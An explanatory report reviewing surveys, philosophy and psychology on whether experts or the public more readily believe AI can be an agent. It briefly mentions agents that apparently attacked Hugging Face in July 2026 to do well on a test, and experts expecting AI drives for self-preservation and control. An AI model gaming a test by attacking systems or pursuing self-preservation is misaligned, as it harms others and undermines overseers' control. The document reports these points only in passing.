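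The two groups broadly agreed about which developments were more likely, despite the headline of Petrova's report. The correlation between their average ratings for the 71 statements was 0.73, where 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together.

### Subjective experience, now and ever

Neither of these surveys asked what AI could ever become. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) came closer by asking for the probability that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist. In May 2024, it surveyed 825 American adults, recruited through Prolific, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It defined an AI system as having subjective experience if the system perceived things, or felt pleasure or pain, from its own point of view.

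Some respondents forecast probabilities for given years, and others forecast years for given probabilities. The first three rows of this table come from those given years. All the figures are medians.

| AI with subjective experience... | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| exists already | 1% | 5% |
| will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

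The last row contradicts the observation, at least for subjective experience. The researchers were less inclined than the public to think that AI would never have it, and the difference is statistically significant, though the averages (29% and 37%) are closer together than the medians. When Dreksler and colleagues combined both kinds of forecast, they found no significant difference in the year by which each group thought AI with subjective experience would be more likely than not to exist.

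The public gave slightly higher probabilities than the researchers for the present and for 2034, but a lower one for 2100. Pew asked about the next 20 years and Brauner and colleagues about the next ten, so all three surveys would be consistent if experts were more doubtful than the public about AI minds in the near future and less doubtful in the long run. Someone who discussed only the next few years with academics could then conclude that they rejected the idea altogether. This explanation is speculative, since the differences for the present and 2034 are small and the surveys asked about different things.

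Subjective experience is also distinct from agency, and lay people may be less likely than researchers to distinguish it from ability. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, judge or author of complex books, but most researchers did not think it necessary for any of the tasks listed. Some lay people who predict that AI will have experiences may therefore be predicting only that it will be very capable.

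Both groups were willing to treat an AI system with subjective experience as something like a responsible agent rather than a tool. Strong majorities agreed that it should be accountable for its actions and behave honestly and fairly. But the question asked people to assume that the system had subjective experience and say how it should behave, so the answers don't show how many people expect such a system to exist.

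In the same survey, Dreksler and colleagues also asked both groups directly about agency. Before defining subjective experience, they asked which mental capacities a thing needs to have agency, and then when AI would first have it. This order is sensible because the first answer shows what each person meant by the word. The main article concentrates on subjective experience and does not compare the two groups' forecasts for agency. Those forecasts would be a better test of the observation than anything in the tables above.

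### Other differences between the groups

Even a clear difference between experts and the public would not show that technical training caused it, because the experts in these surveys also differed from the public in age, sex, use of AI, occupation and sometimes country.

In the German study, the median expert was about 37 years old and the median member of the public was 51. Women made up 21% of the experts and 52% of the public. In the American study of metaphors by Cheng and colleagues, women and people over about 37 were more likely to describe AI in human-like terms. If the same is true in Germany, the public sample's age and sex makeup would probably lead it to attribute more of a mind to AI than the experts did, even if knowledge of AI made no difference. Brauner and colleagues compared the two groups' ratings without adjusting for age or sex.

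Pew's results suggest how much of the gap between experts and the public sex can explain, although only for a question about optimism. Sixty-three percent of male experts and 36% of female experts thought that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The figure for all experts was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of them were men. If half had been women, and each sex had answered the same way, the figure would have been about 50%. Only 17% of the public was positive, so the different proportion of women accounts for about 6 points of the 39-point gap. Even female experts were more positive than men in the general public, of whom 22% were positive. The effect of sex on beliefs about agency may be larger or smaller.

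It is harder to guess how using AI affects people's willingness to see it as an agent. Experts presumably use AI far more than the public, and they seem to overestimate how often other people use it. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that nearly 80% of experts thought people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of adults said they did. Only 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. Earlier surveys disagree about whether familiarity with AI raises or lowers the amount of mind people attribute to it. If familiarity raises it, the experts' heavy use would have made them more accepting of AI agency, and some other difference between the groups must have outweighed that effect in the Pew survey.

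People who have never used a chatbot can still have firm ideas about AI. Yam told Wiblin that many respondents, asked to describe the risks of AI in their own words, mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but she could not remember a similar film about smartphones. In both of the films they mentioned, a machine turns on people. This may be why the German public leaned towards expecting AI to escape human control, and was less dismissive than the experts were of the idea that AI would consider humans a threat. AI experts have seen these films too, but they have other sources of information about AI.

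Experts also have a professional interest in AI, but it is unclear which answer this would favour. A company might want its product to seem capable of acting alone, or it might want customers to think the product is easy to control. In the Pew survey, 63% of experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. McClain and colleagues found a larger gap in confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Of the university experts, 60% had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at companies. In Field's survey, experts in industry agreed slightly more than academics did that future AIs will be tools. These differences suggest that employers can influence experts' opinions, or that people choose employers whose views they share.

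How researchers find their experts may matter more than any of this. Pew searched the programmes of conferences on many subjects and did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows what a representative group of AI experts looks like. Brauner and colleagues invited about 450 people from their own academic networks and among authors and speakers in the field, and encouraged them to pass on the invitation. Eleven of the 119 experts in the final sample said they had only basic knowledge of AI. Dreksler and colleagues chose at random from a list of people who had published in 2022. Just 6.2% of those who received the email took part, but the email described the survey only as related to AI and offered the equivalent of $50, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to reply. None of the three surveys focused on safety researchers, who in Field's small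 sample were the least inclined to think that future AIs will be tools. A survey that recruited experts at an AI safety conference could easily find that they accept AI agency more readily than the public does.

The public samples also have problems. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, a more representative public might have been even more doubtful that sentient AI is possible, because Prolific users were slightly more likely than the Ipsos sample to think it is. That would widen the gap with the researchers. The public sample was also entirely American, while the researchers included people in China and Israel. In the German study, the public answered in German and the experts in English. Only Pew compared experts and lay people from the same country.

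### How to test the observation

These results neither support nor contradict the observation about agency itself. The surveys by Pew and by Brauner and colleagues give it weak support on related questions, because experts were more doubtful than the public about AI that thinks independently, is conscious or escapes control within the next ten or twenty years. But researchers were less doubtful than the public that AI could ever have subjective experience, which goes against the observation. None of these questions was about goals, and no survey here sampled the Indian public or compared AI researchers with academics in other fields.

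A better survey would put a question like this to each group:

"Could an AI system ever pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and that is not just a step towards a goal that somebody did give it?"

The possible answers would be "yes", "no" and "not sure". The second half of the question is clumsy, but without it a respondent could point to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which probably did so to do well on a test that people had set. "Ever" removes the deadline, and the question omits the words "agent", "think" and "conscious" because engineers and lay people may understand them differently. The researchers should first ask a few dozen people to explain the question in their own words, to check that it is clear.

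A second question would be whether an AI system could work towards a goal for days while choosing its own steps. Most experts would probably say yes, since companies already sell systems that come close to this. People who answered yes to this question and no to the first would accept AI as an agent in the sense used here but deny that it could have aims of its own. A survey with only one of the two questions would misclassify many of them.

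The respondents should include AI researchers, academics who have never studied AI, and members of the public outside academia, all in the same country and answering in the same language. If historians and chemists answered like the AI researchers, something about academics in general would explain the difference from the public better than technical knowledge would. A short quiz on how language models work would show whether knowledge also made a difference within each group. The invitation should not mention agency, and the survey should record age, sex, employer and use of AI to allow comparisons between similar people.

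If the true figures were the invented 40% and 25%, the survey would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard significance test. Detecting a difference of only five points, such as 40% and 35%, would take about 1,500 in each group, which is more experts than even Pew recruited. Adjusting for age and sex would require still more people, particularly women among the AI researchers.

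## Why knowing how a system works may make its agency harder to believe

Academics resist the idea of AI agency more than other people do, according to *Avoiding metaphysics means giving bad philosophy a free pass*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post argues that people who know how an AI system works struggle to believe it could act for itself because, without admitting it, they believe that only living things can. The surveys don't settle whether experts are more sceptical than the public about agency, so the post may explain a difference that doesn't exist. But experiments can separately test its claim about how technical knowledge affects a person's beliefs.

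### The argument from dualism

Dualism is the view that minds and matter are different kinds of thing. Few engineers would defend it, but the author thinks many of them hold a version of it. The argument has four steps:

1. People tacitly believe that living things can start new chains of causes and that inanimate objects cannot.
2. They also believe that anything that reduces to a known process cannot start one.
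3. The better someone knows an AI system, the more clearly they see that it is such a process.
4. So people with technical knowledge deny that AI could be an agent, while people who see only a black box can accept it.

Starting a new chain of causes means doing something that earlier events did not settle. A billiard ball only passes on the push it received. Someone who orders tea usually feels that they could have ordered coffee and that the choice began with them. According to the author, scientists accept in theory that humans are biochemical machines but resist the idea emotionally.

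The argument does not require experts to be more dualist than anyone else. An engineer and a retired teacher may share the same tacit belief about living things and differ only in how well they understand how the machine works.

One commenter had a simpler explanation for why people think AI is passive. Ordinary computers wait for instructions because most buyers want them to, and people may assume that AI does the same. On this account, people are guessing vaguely by analogy, without any theory of life or causes. The author conceded that this could be right, but still thought that tacit metaphysics played a big role.

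Someone who is generalising from a laptop should change their mind after watching a program work unattended for two days, because the program doesn't behave like a laptop. A tacit dualist would still say that it only looks as if it is acting. The laptop analogy better explains why many lay people see AI as a tool. It does not easily explain why experts would be more sceptical than the public, since experts know best how much software already runs without user input.

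Another commenter wondered whether people who work on AI in India, where most of the author's conversations took place, are more likely than their Western counterparts to have a religious or spiritual idea of human nature. A third thought that dualism was just as common in the West, and that most scientists there grow up with it and unlearn it only for their work. Neither offered data. The author had heard similar arguments from people in the West.

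The claim's main weakness is that a tacit belief is hard to disprove. If an engineer says that she is not a dualist, the author can reply that she is one emotionally. With an independent measure of dualism, researchers could check whether the people who score highest are also the ones who deny that AI could be an agent.

### Active, or free of causes

The claim that a known process cannot start a new chain of causes counts against its agency only if agents must start such chains. The commenter who raised the laptop analogy objected that the author had changed the meaning of "agentic" from "not passive" to having "spooky metaphysical free will". Something made entirely of mechanical parts can still be an agent in the first sense. The author replied that the post was describing how people think, and that people who know how AI works inside feel the conflict most strongly because they can't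 separate the two ideas.

Recent definitions of agency mostly support the commenter. *Agency in humans and AI* defines agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and contrasts it with passive AI systems. *AI & Agency*, by Newman, Birhane and colleagues, describes goal-directed behaviour as persisting despite obstacles in a way that the behaviour of inanimate objects does not. A dog that wants to get down a hill will go round a wall, whereas a stone rolling down the hill will stop at it. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines a system's goal by the changes the system adapts to. If a chatbot alters its answers to suit each user's politics, then pleasing the user may be its goal. All three definitions treat an agent as part of the ordinary chain of causes, and the third requires it to be.

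An expert who says in a survey that AI cannot be agentic may therefore be denying only that it can act without prior causes. The proposed explanation for the expert's answer would then be correct, but the expert would not be disagreeing with a lay person who said yes because chatbots seem to do things by themselves.

*Subjectivity vs Agency*, another forum post, suggests why people might think that a known process rules out a purpose. As science advanced, explanations by mechanism replaced explanations by purpose. People stopped saying that heavenly bodies wanted anything and calculated their movements instead. They then separated the human mind from the mechanical world to protect their own sense of choice. This history is much too brief to show why anyone today thinks as they do. But even an engineer who doesn't believe in souls could have learned from a scientific education to expect that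 finding a mechanism will remove the need for a purpose, in AI as elsewhere.

### What experts see when they look inside

Many people with technical knowledge of AI accept machine agency, which also counts against the claim that such knowledge reveals an automaton. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought that many people who work on deep learning or AI safety, perhaps most, believe artificial neural networks can be conscious and can be people. This was only an impression, and being conscious or a person is more than being an agent. But Field's survey gives similar evidence, since half of his experts expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

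People can also know how a system works without being able to explain its behavior. A programmer who writes a payroll program knows why it does each thing it does because they wrote a rule for it. The engineers who train a language model know the arithmetic it performs and the procedure that adjusted its billions of numbers, but they usually cannot say which of those numbers led it to give one answer rather than another. Working closely with the system may show some of them how little anybody understands about it.

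Some lay people also think they know how AI works. Many respondents in the poll that Mishra analysed thought that it follows its programmers' rules or a script. This mechanism is the wrong one, and it leaves less room for agency than the real one does. Teaching these people how a language model works could make them more willing to think that it might be an agent.

### "Whatever we know how to order it to perform"

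The idea that a machine cannot act for itself because it only follows instructions is much older than neural networks. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Alan Turing replied to her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with Douglas Hartree, the physicist who had objected to the phrase "electronic brain", that her remark did not rule out a machine that could learn. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us, saying that machines often surprised him. He thought the claim wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every rule in a program and still not know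 what it will do. Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

Surprise is not enough for agency, since a roulette wheel is surprising too. But Turing's reply does show that people can tell a machine which rules to follow without telling it which actions to take, a difference that "it does what it is told" obscures. People don't write most of the rules a modern language model follows, and the model can do things that nobody would know how to order, in Lovelace's sense, such as recognise sarcasm.

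People kept making the argument after Turing challenged it, and the computer industry repeated it to reassure nervous customers. In the early 1960s Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discussed it in an essay about attitudes to intelligent machines, with the computer cast as an obedient slave. That comparison weakens the argument, because a slave who obeys every order is still an agent who has to work out how to carry the orders out.

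Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that people call a performance intelligent when they admire it and do not understand it, so they stop calling it intelligent once they understand how it works. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, wrote in 1966 that once someone explains a program in plain language, its magic crumbles and the observer thinks, "I could have written that".

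Minsky and the LessWrong author both expect knowledge of how a machine works to weaken belief that it has a mind, but for different reasons. Minsky thought people attributed something special to the machine because it was mysterious, and that explaining it removes the mystery. His account doesn't depend on any belief about living things, and he thought our view of human minds might change in the same way if we ever understood them. On the LessWrong author's dualist account, understanding human minds should not weaken our belief in them.

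### "It is just statistics"

People who deny that a language model is an agent now tend to say that it is "just statistics". According to the LessWrong post, they mean that deterministic processes can never be agentic. Some may mean this, but "just statistics" is an odd way to put it, since a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random. Others probably mean that the model has no understanding or only imitates what people have written.

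Both Lovelace's argument and the modern one are incomplete:

- A computer does only what its program makes it do, so it is not an agent.
- A language model only calculates which words are likely to come next, so it is not an agent.

The second half of each sentence doesn't follow from the first. The arguments need another premise, that nothing that follows a program or works by calculating probabilities can choose actions to reach a goal. A chess program seems to be a counterexample. Anyone who defends the premise must also explain why a similar one doesn't apply to people, whose brains follow the laws of chemistry.

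Someone who denies that a language model is an agent because its behavior comes from a physical process has to say whether the same argument applies to people. They could say that humans have something no physical process could supply, which is explicit dualism. They could accept that people are not agents either, but then the word no longer distinguishes people from computers. Most engineers would presumably prefer to say that the process in the brain is of the right kind and the process in a language model is not. They might point out that a model has no needs, that it keeps no aims from one conversation to the next, or that it learned only to copy.

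This last answer does not assume dualism, even tacitly. It is a claim about particular systems that evidence can count against. For example, the argument that a system has no aims lasting from one conversation to the next is weaker for a programming agent that keeps notes on an unfinished task and returns to it the next day. Somebody who says "just statistics" may hold any of these views, so an interviewer who hears the phrase should ask what a machine would need besides statistics to count as an agent.

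### Two explanations of one chess move

Daniel Dennett argued that a mechanistic explanation need not compete with one that mentions goals. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) illustrates them with examples. A chemist who predicts how molecules will behave from the laws of physics takes the physical stance. A driver who expects the car to slow down when she presses the brake takes the design stance, because she relies on what the car is built to do, without needing to know anything about its atoms. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

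Suppose a chess program moves its knight to a square where it attacks your queen and rook at once. In terms of physics, electrical charges moved through the chip. In terms of design, the program listed its legal moves, looked several moves ahead along each, scored the resulting positions and played the move that led to the best score. In terms of goals, it wants to win your queen or rook and believes you can't save both. These descriptions are compatible. The program pursues its goal by searching through possible moves, so learning about the search doesn't show that the program lacks the goal.

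Talk of goals also helps where the other descriptions do badly. A chess player with thirty seconds left cannot calculate what the chip is doing, but she can predict that the program will take her queen if she leaves it undefended. She can predict the same of a program with almost entirely different code. The design stance is better for explaining mistakes. A program that looks only six moves ahead may take a pawn and lose the game ten moves later, which nobody would predict from the goal of winning. Marchesi and colleagues say that people are free to switch between stances, depending on which explanation works best.

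Another of Dennett's chess examples may explain why experts in particular miss a program's goals. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he described a programmer who complained that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful for an opponent to know, but no line of the code contained an instruction to move the queen early. The tendency came from the way the program's parts worked together. An engineer who looked for the goal in the code would not find it and might conclude that it was not there, even without believing that living things are special.

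A good objection to Dennett is that a useful description may still be false. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *On the moral patiency of non-sentient beings* says that an algorithm can't really have goals, although it is useful to model it as if it did. The commenter thinks that algorithms exist only from the point of view of the conscious beings who interpret them. This is an open statement of something close to what the LessWrong author says people believe tacitly, but it is about consciousness, not about starting new chains of causes. Marchesi and colleagues also accept that people may treat a robot as if it had mental states without thinking that it has any.

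The objection matters less for agency as this report uses the term than for richer notions of it. The chess program's search selects actions to reach a goal, whether or not anyone is observing it. But Dennett's critics can fairly say that successfully predicting the program's moves doesn't show whether it really wants to win.

### Experiments on dualism and free will

Psychologists have found signs of dualism in people who might not call themselves dualists. In *Adults Are Intuitive Mind–Body Dualists* (2015), Forstmann and Burgmer asked people to imagine a perfect physical copy of a person. Participants were more confident that the copy would share the original's physical properties than its mental ones, though a strict materialist should expect it to share both. This result supports the idea that people tacitly separate minds from matter, but it does not show that they think only living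 things can start a chain of causes.

In an experiment reported in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism* (2007), Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran told some participants about beings whose decisions were completely caused by thoughts, desires and plans, and told others about beings whose decisions were completely caused by chemical reactions and neural processes. The second group was less willing to attribute free will to the beings.

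This supports the claim that people think a known physical process leaves no room for agency, or at least for free will. But it fits poorly with the rest of the dualist argument, because the beings in the chemical version made decisions with brains, as people do, and participants still doubted their free will. How someone describes the cause seems to matter more than whether the thing is alive. Minsky had predicted something like this when he wrote that human minds might lose their mystery too.

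Brain scans offer some evidence that people treat humans as a special case. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, a review, describes a study in which people in a scanner interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program. Only interacting with the human activated the brain areas associated with thinking about other minds. In another study in the review, participants ascribed intentions to human agents more often than to artificial ones. Neither result shows whether people are separating humans from everything else or living things from inanimate ones. To test that, researchers would need to include a nonhuman animal, such as a dog.

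### Explaining a robot's behaviour

Marchesi and colleagues measured how readily people choose explanations that mention mental states. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenes, each made up of three photographs of iCub, a child-sized robot, grasping, pointing at or looking at things. Below each scene were a mechanistic explanation, which mentioned a cause such as calibration or a malfunction, and a mentalistic one, which mentioned a cause such as curiosity or a desire. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic).

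The average score was 40.7, so people leaned slightly towards the mechanistic explanations. Averages for individual scenes ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above. They also tended to push the slider well to one side.

If familiarity with machines makes mentalistic explanations less attractive, people familiar with robots should score lower. They did, averaging 36.7 compared with 41.5 for everyone else. But only 17 participants had any familiarity with robots, and a gap this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21). The published figures imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from about 3 points in the opposite direction to 13 points in the expected one, so the experiment cannot show that familiarity makes no difference. Familiarity with robots is also a poor measure of whether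 someone knows how they work, since a person who has often watched a robot greet visitors at an airport may know nothing about its software.

The slider makes people trade one kind of explanation off against the other. Someone who agreed with Dennett might think that iCub looked at the ball because its software directed the cameras to moving objects and also because it was following the ball. That person would have to put the slider in the middle, which would look like indecision. In effect, the questionnaire is built on the assumption that a mechanism excludes a goal, which is what people believe if the dualist explanation is right. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, developed and validated a new version of the task but kept the contrast between mechanistic and mentalistic descriptions. Having people rate the two explanations separately for each scene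 would show whether engineers treat them as incompatible more often than other people do.

*Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) reviews research suggesting that people's social responses to a robot may depend on what they believe about how it works. If so, researchers could usefully vary those beliefs directly, for example by showing some participants how the robot's software works before they see the photographs.

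### AI literacy and magic

The best evidence that knowledge makes AI less impressive comes from consumer research. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI and found in seven studies that those who knew less were generally more willing to use it. Their explanation resembles Weizenbaum's. Somebody who knows little about AI may think a program needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny, which makes it seem like magic. Somebody who knows more realises that it only needs to find patterns in a lot of jokes.

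Two of the studies measured this sense of magic by asking participants to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems supernatural." Another statement was that AI's inner workings would look like a magic show.

| | Study of 1,006 Americans | Study of 1,000 Prolific users |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the knowledge test | 25 | 17 |
| Change in magic rating for each extra correct answer | -0.09 | -0.13 |
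| Correlation implied by the results | about -0.34 | about -0.21 |

The larger effect means that a person with 18 correct answers would rate AI about 0.9 points less magical than a person with 8. Knowledge accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings in the first study and 4% in the second. These are respectable effects for a survey of this kind, but many knowledgeable people still find AI magical, and many less knowledgeable people don't.

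The people who knew less were more impressed by AI in some ways, but in the Prolific study they thought it less capable of tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article. They were also more afraid of it, on a scale that combined the fear that AI will turn against humans with fears that people will lose their humanity, become obsolete or lose touch with each other. The first of these fears is the closest these studies come to measuring belief in AI's agency, but the correlation between knowledge and the whole scale was only about -0.11. The experts in the American and German surveys similarly combined high expectations of AI with doubts about AI minds.

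In the last of their seven studies, which is the most interesting for the dualist explanation, Tully and colleagues asked 1,006 people whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do various tasks. Half of the participants rated tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and the rest rated tasks such as checking facts for a news outlet. Compared with people who knew more about AI, those who knew less were more willing to let it do the first kind of task and less willing to let it do the second. Knowledge therefore does not lower people's opinion of AI for every task. It seems to matter most where a machine appears to have something that people think only humans have, much as the LessWrong author would expect.

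Still, the studies measured magic, awe and willingness to use AI. Participants were not asked whether AI has goals, or even whether it has the sense of humour that the explanation relies on, and a person can find AI magical without thinking it has goals. Participants in both studies in the table also took the knowledge test before they rated how magical AI seemed, and struggling through 25 questions about AI may make it seem more mysterious.

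It is also unclear whether knowledge caused the difference, because Tully and colleagues tested what people already knew and did not teach them anything. In another of their studies, scores on the AI test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a test of history, biology, geography and literature. The link between AI knowledge and use of AI remained after adjusting for general knowledge, but that study did not measure whether people saw AI as magical. People who read widely might be less inclined to call anything supernatural, whatever they know about AI.

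### Teaching people how a model works

An experiment that explains a system to some people and not to others avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues came closest with their short video about how language models generate text. The video did not lower people's ratings of the models' mental capacities, though it should have if learning how a model works were enough to make people doubt those capacities.

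The video taught people something, or at least made them more careful. In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues found that viewers were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers from a language model. So the video's lack of effect on the mental capacities people attributed to language models was probably not due to everyone ignoring it.

The first experiment could have missed a small effect, though. Chen and colleagues planned it to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, and each group had about 117 people. It would probably have missed an effect half that size. Ratings of mental capacities also cover much more than agency, from doing computations to feeling tired. The experiment compared different groups after the videos rather than the same people before and after, so it cannot show whether some participants became more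 sceptical while others became less so.

Tully and colleagues warn that it is hard to meaningfully improve people's knowledge of AI in a short time, so a university course would be a fairer test than a video. Researchers could ask machine learning students, and similar students taking another subject, whether an AI system could pursue goals, once at the start of term and again at the end. At the start they could also ask everyone Forstmann and Burgmer's question about the perfect copy, to measure dualism without relying on what people admit to. If the LessWrong author is right, the students who doubt that a copy would share the original's mental properties should become the most sceptical about AI. If Minsky was right, scepticism should grow with understanding, whatever the students think about copies. If the course changes nothing, experts may have been sceptical before they chose the subject.

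## Why lay people may defer to the views of others

The argument from dualism offers a reason why engineers might doubt that AI could be an agent, but it doesn't explain why anyone else would believe it could. In the comments under *Avoiding metaphysics means giving bad philosophy a free pass*, the author says lay people are more open to the idea because they see AI as a black box. But according to the author, they are only "deferring to an outside view that sounds convincing" and have not built a model of their own.

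Deference means holding a belief because others hold it, without having worked through the reasons. Not knowing how an AI system works isn't enough to make people believe it is an agent. People who don't know how a vending machine works don't conclude that it has aims. Ignorance only removes one possible objection to the belief, so the belief must have another source, which the author assumes is other people.

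The belief that an AI system is an agent could also come from watching it. Suppose a woman asks an AI system to book a flight and sees it run into an error, then try another airline. If she concludes that it is pursuing a goal, she has built a crude model of it herself rather than deferring to anyone. A chess player reasons in much the same way when she predicts that a program will take her queen. A ten-minute conversation with the woman might not reveal this reasoning, because people often struggle to put their reasons into words. Nor do all lay people see AI as a black box. Many respondents in the poll that Mishra analysed had a model of how a chatbot works, although it was wrong.

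### Two meanings of "outside view"

The author used "outside view" to mean an opinion adopted from others, and "inside view" to mean a person's own understanding of the problem. Forecasters instead use "outside view" to mean an estimate based on how similar cases turned out, and "inside view" to mean one based on the details of the case at hand. A builder who expects a kitchen to take six weeks because he has planned every stage is taking the forecaster's inside view. If he expects ten weeks because his last five kitchens took about that long, he is taking the outside view, even though he isn't relying on anyone else's opinion.

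These two kinds of outside view can lead to opposite conclusions. A retired teacher who remembers many failed promises about computers might therefore doubt that AI will ever have goals of its own. If she instead adopted Yoshua Bengio's opinion, she would expect AI agents and worry about them. The two kinds overlap if she uses experts' track records to decide whom to believe.

### Deferring to the tool view

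Deferring to others can lead lay people to see AI as either an agent or a tool. Someone who trusts Harari will think that AI is an agent, while someone who trusts Margaryan will think that it isn't, and neither has to understand how AI works. Anyone who believed the computer industry's reassurances in the 1950s took the industry's word that computers were tools.

Deference can explain why people hold a belief they can't defend, but not which belief they hold. It can explain why lay people would accept AI agency more readily than academics only if the people they listen to mostly describe AI as an agent. Since experts are divided, a public that trusted them completely could end up just as divided.

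Academics, like lay people, can defer to the views of others. Most of the experts Field surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Some of those who expected AI to remain a tool may have thought so mainly because their colleagues did.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that deferring to experts is often the rational choice. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies. Hardwig says they can still have good reasons for the belief if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. Their reasons concern the expert, for example that she has done the necessary research, rather than the link between smoking and cancer.

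He thinks this holds even for people who could never do the research or understand its results. He gives the example of his own belief in relativity, though he struggled so badly with calculus that he may never be able to grasp the evidence for it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would also end up with crude and untested opinions.

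On Hardwig's account, a lay person may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they are any good. She can reasonably refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying, unwilling to admit a mistake or covering for colleagues. If the experts disagree and she can't tell which are best, she should suspend judgement, or admit that her choice has no rational basis.

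Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts applies to questions on which long study makes mistakes less likely. It is harder to apply to beliefs about AI agency, partly because the experts disagree. It is also less clear that studying a program helps an engineer determine whether it has aims of its own, since that depends partly on what an aim is. A lay person could easily defer to an engineer who is an expert on how the program works but not on whether it has aims.

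### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about lay people faced with rival experts. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials and reputation among specialists, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can seldom judge the arguments directly, because she can't check premises about matters such as what training does to a neural network. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice is using the debate as evidence of who knows more. A reader of the exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could try this without knowing any computer science. Goldman acknowledges that it is easy to get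 wrong, because a practised debater can sound better informed than he is.

An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone who knew nothing about cancer could use that finding. The direction of bias is harder to identify with AI, since companies have reasons to favour either view. A safety researcher whose grants depend on concern about AI also has an interest in the answer. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is particularly hard for outsiders to detect.

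He thinks that track records may be the best evidence. A novice can check some track records without already knowing the right answers, because some become obvious later. Today only an astronomer can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the city will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, anyone can now see that Gwern was closer to right than Karnofsky about whether companies would sell agents.

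One correct answer to a question with only a few possible answers is weak evidence of expertise, because somebody was bound to get it right. Goldman gives more weight to success on questions with a vast number of possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the Moon. Nobody has a track record on whether AI will ever have aims of its own.

### What a second expert adds

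Counting the experts on each side seems simpler, but it works only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will one day have aims of its own. He then hears an expert say that it will. He believes such experts affirm 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims he found equally likely, 200 would be true and 800 false. The expert would affirm 160 of the true claims and 240 of the false ones, so 160 of the 400 affirmed claims would be true. His belief should rise to 40%. He should still think the claim is more likely false than true, despite the word of a reliable expert, because he began with good reason to doubt it.

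The effect of a second expert depends on how that expert reached an opinion:

| Second expert | True claims remaining | False claims remaining | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms after judging independently | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| Affirms after checking some of the first expert's reasons | 144 | 144 | 50% |
| Affirms by repeating the first expert | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Denies after judging independently | 32 | 168 | 16% |

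The second row assumes that, after partial checking, the second expert affirms 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false claims that the first expert affirmed. In the last row, the man ends up slightly more doubtful than before he heard either expert. Experts of this kind rarely deny a true claim, so a denial is stronger evidence than an affirmation.

Goldman shows that the third row doesn't depend on slavish copying. If the second expert agrees with the first 40% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, the agreement adds nothing. It adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right. A guru's thousand followers therefore add nothing to the guru's word if they would believe it whether or not it was true. Independence is also a matter of degree among AI experts. Many people who cite instrumental convergence learned it from the same few papers,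 and many engineers learned what an agent is from the same textbook.

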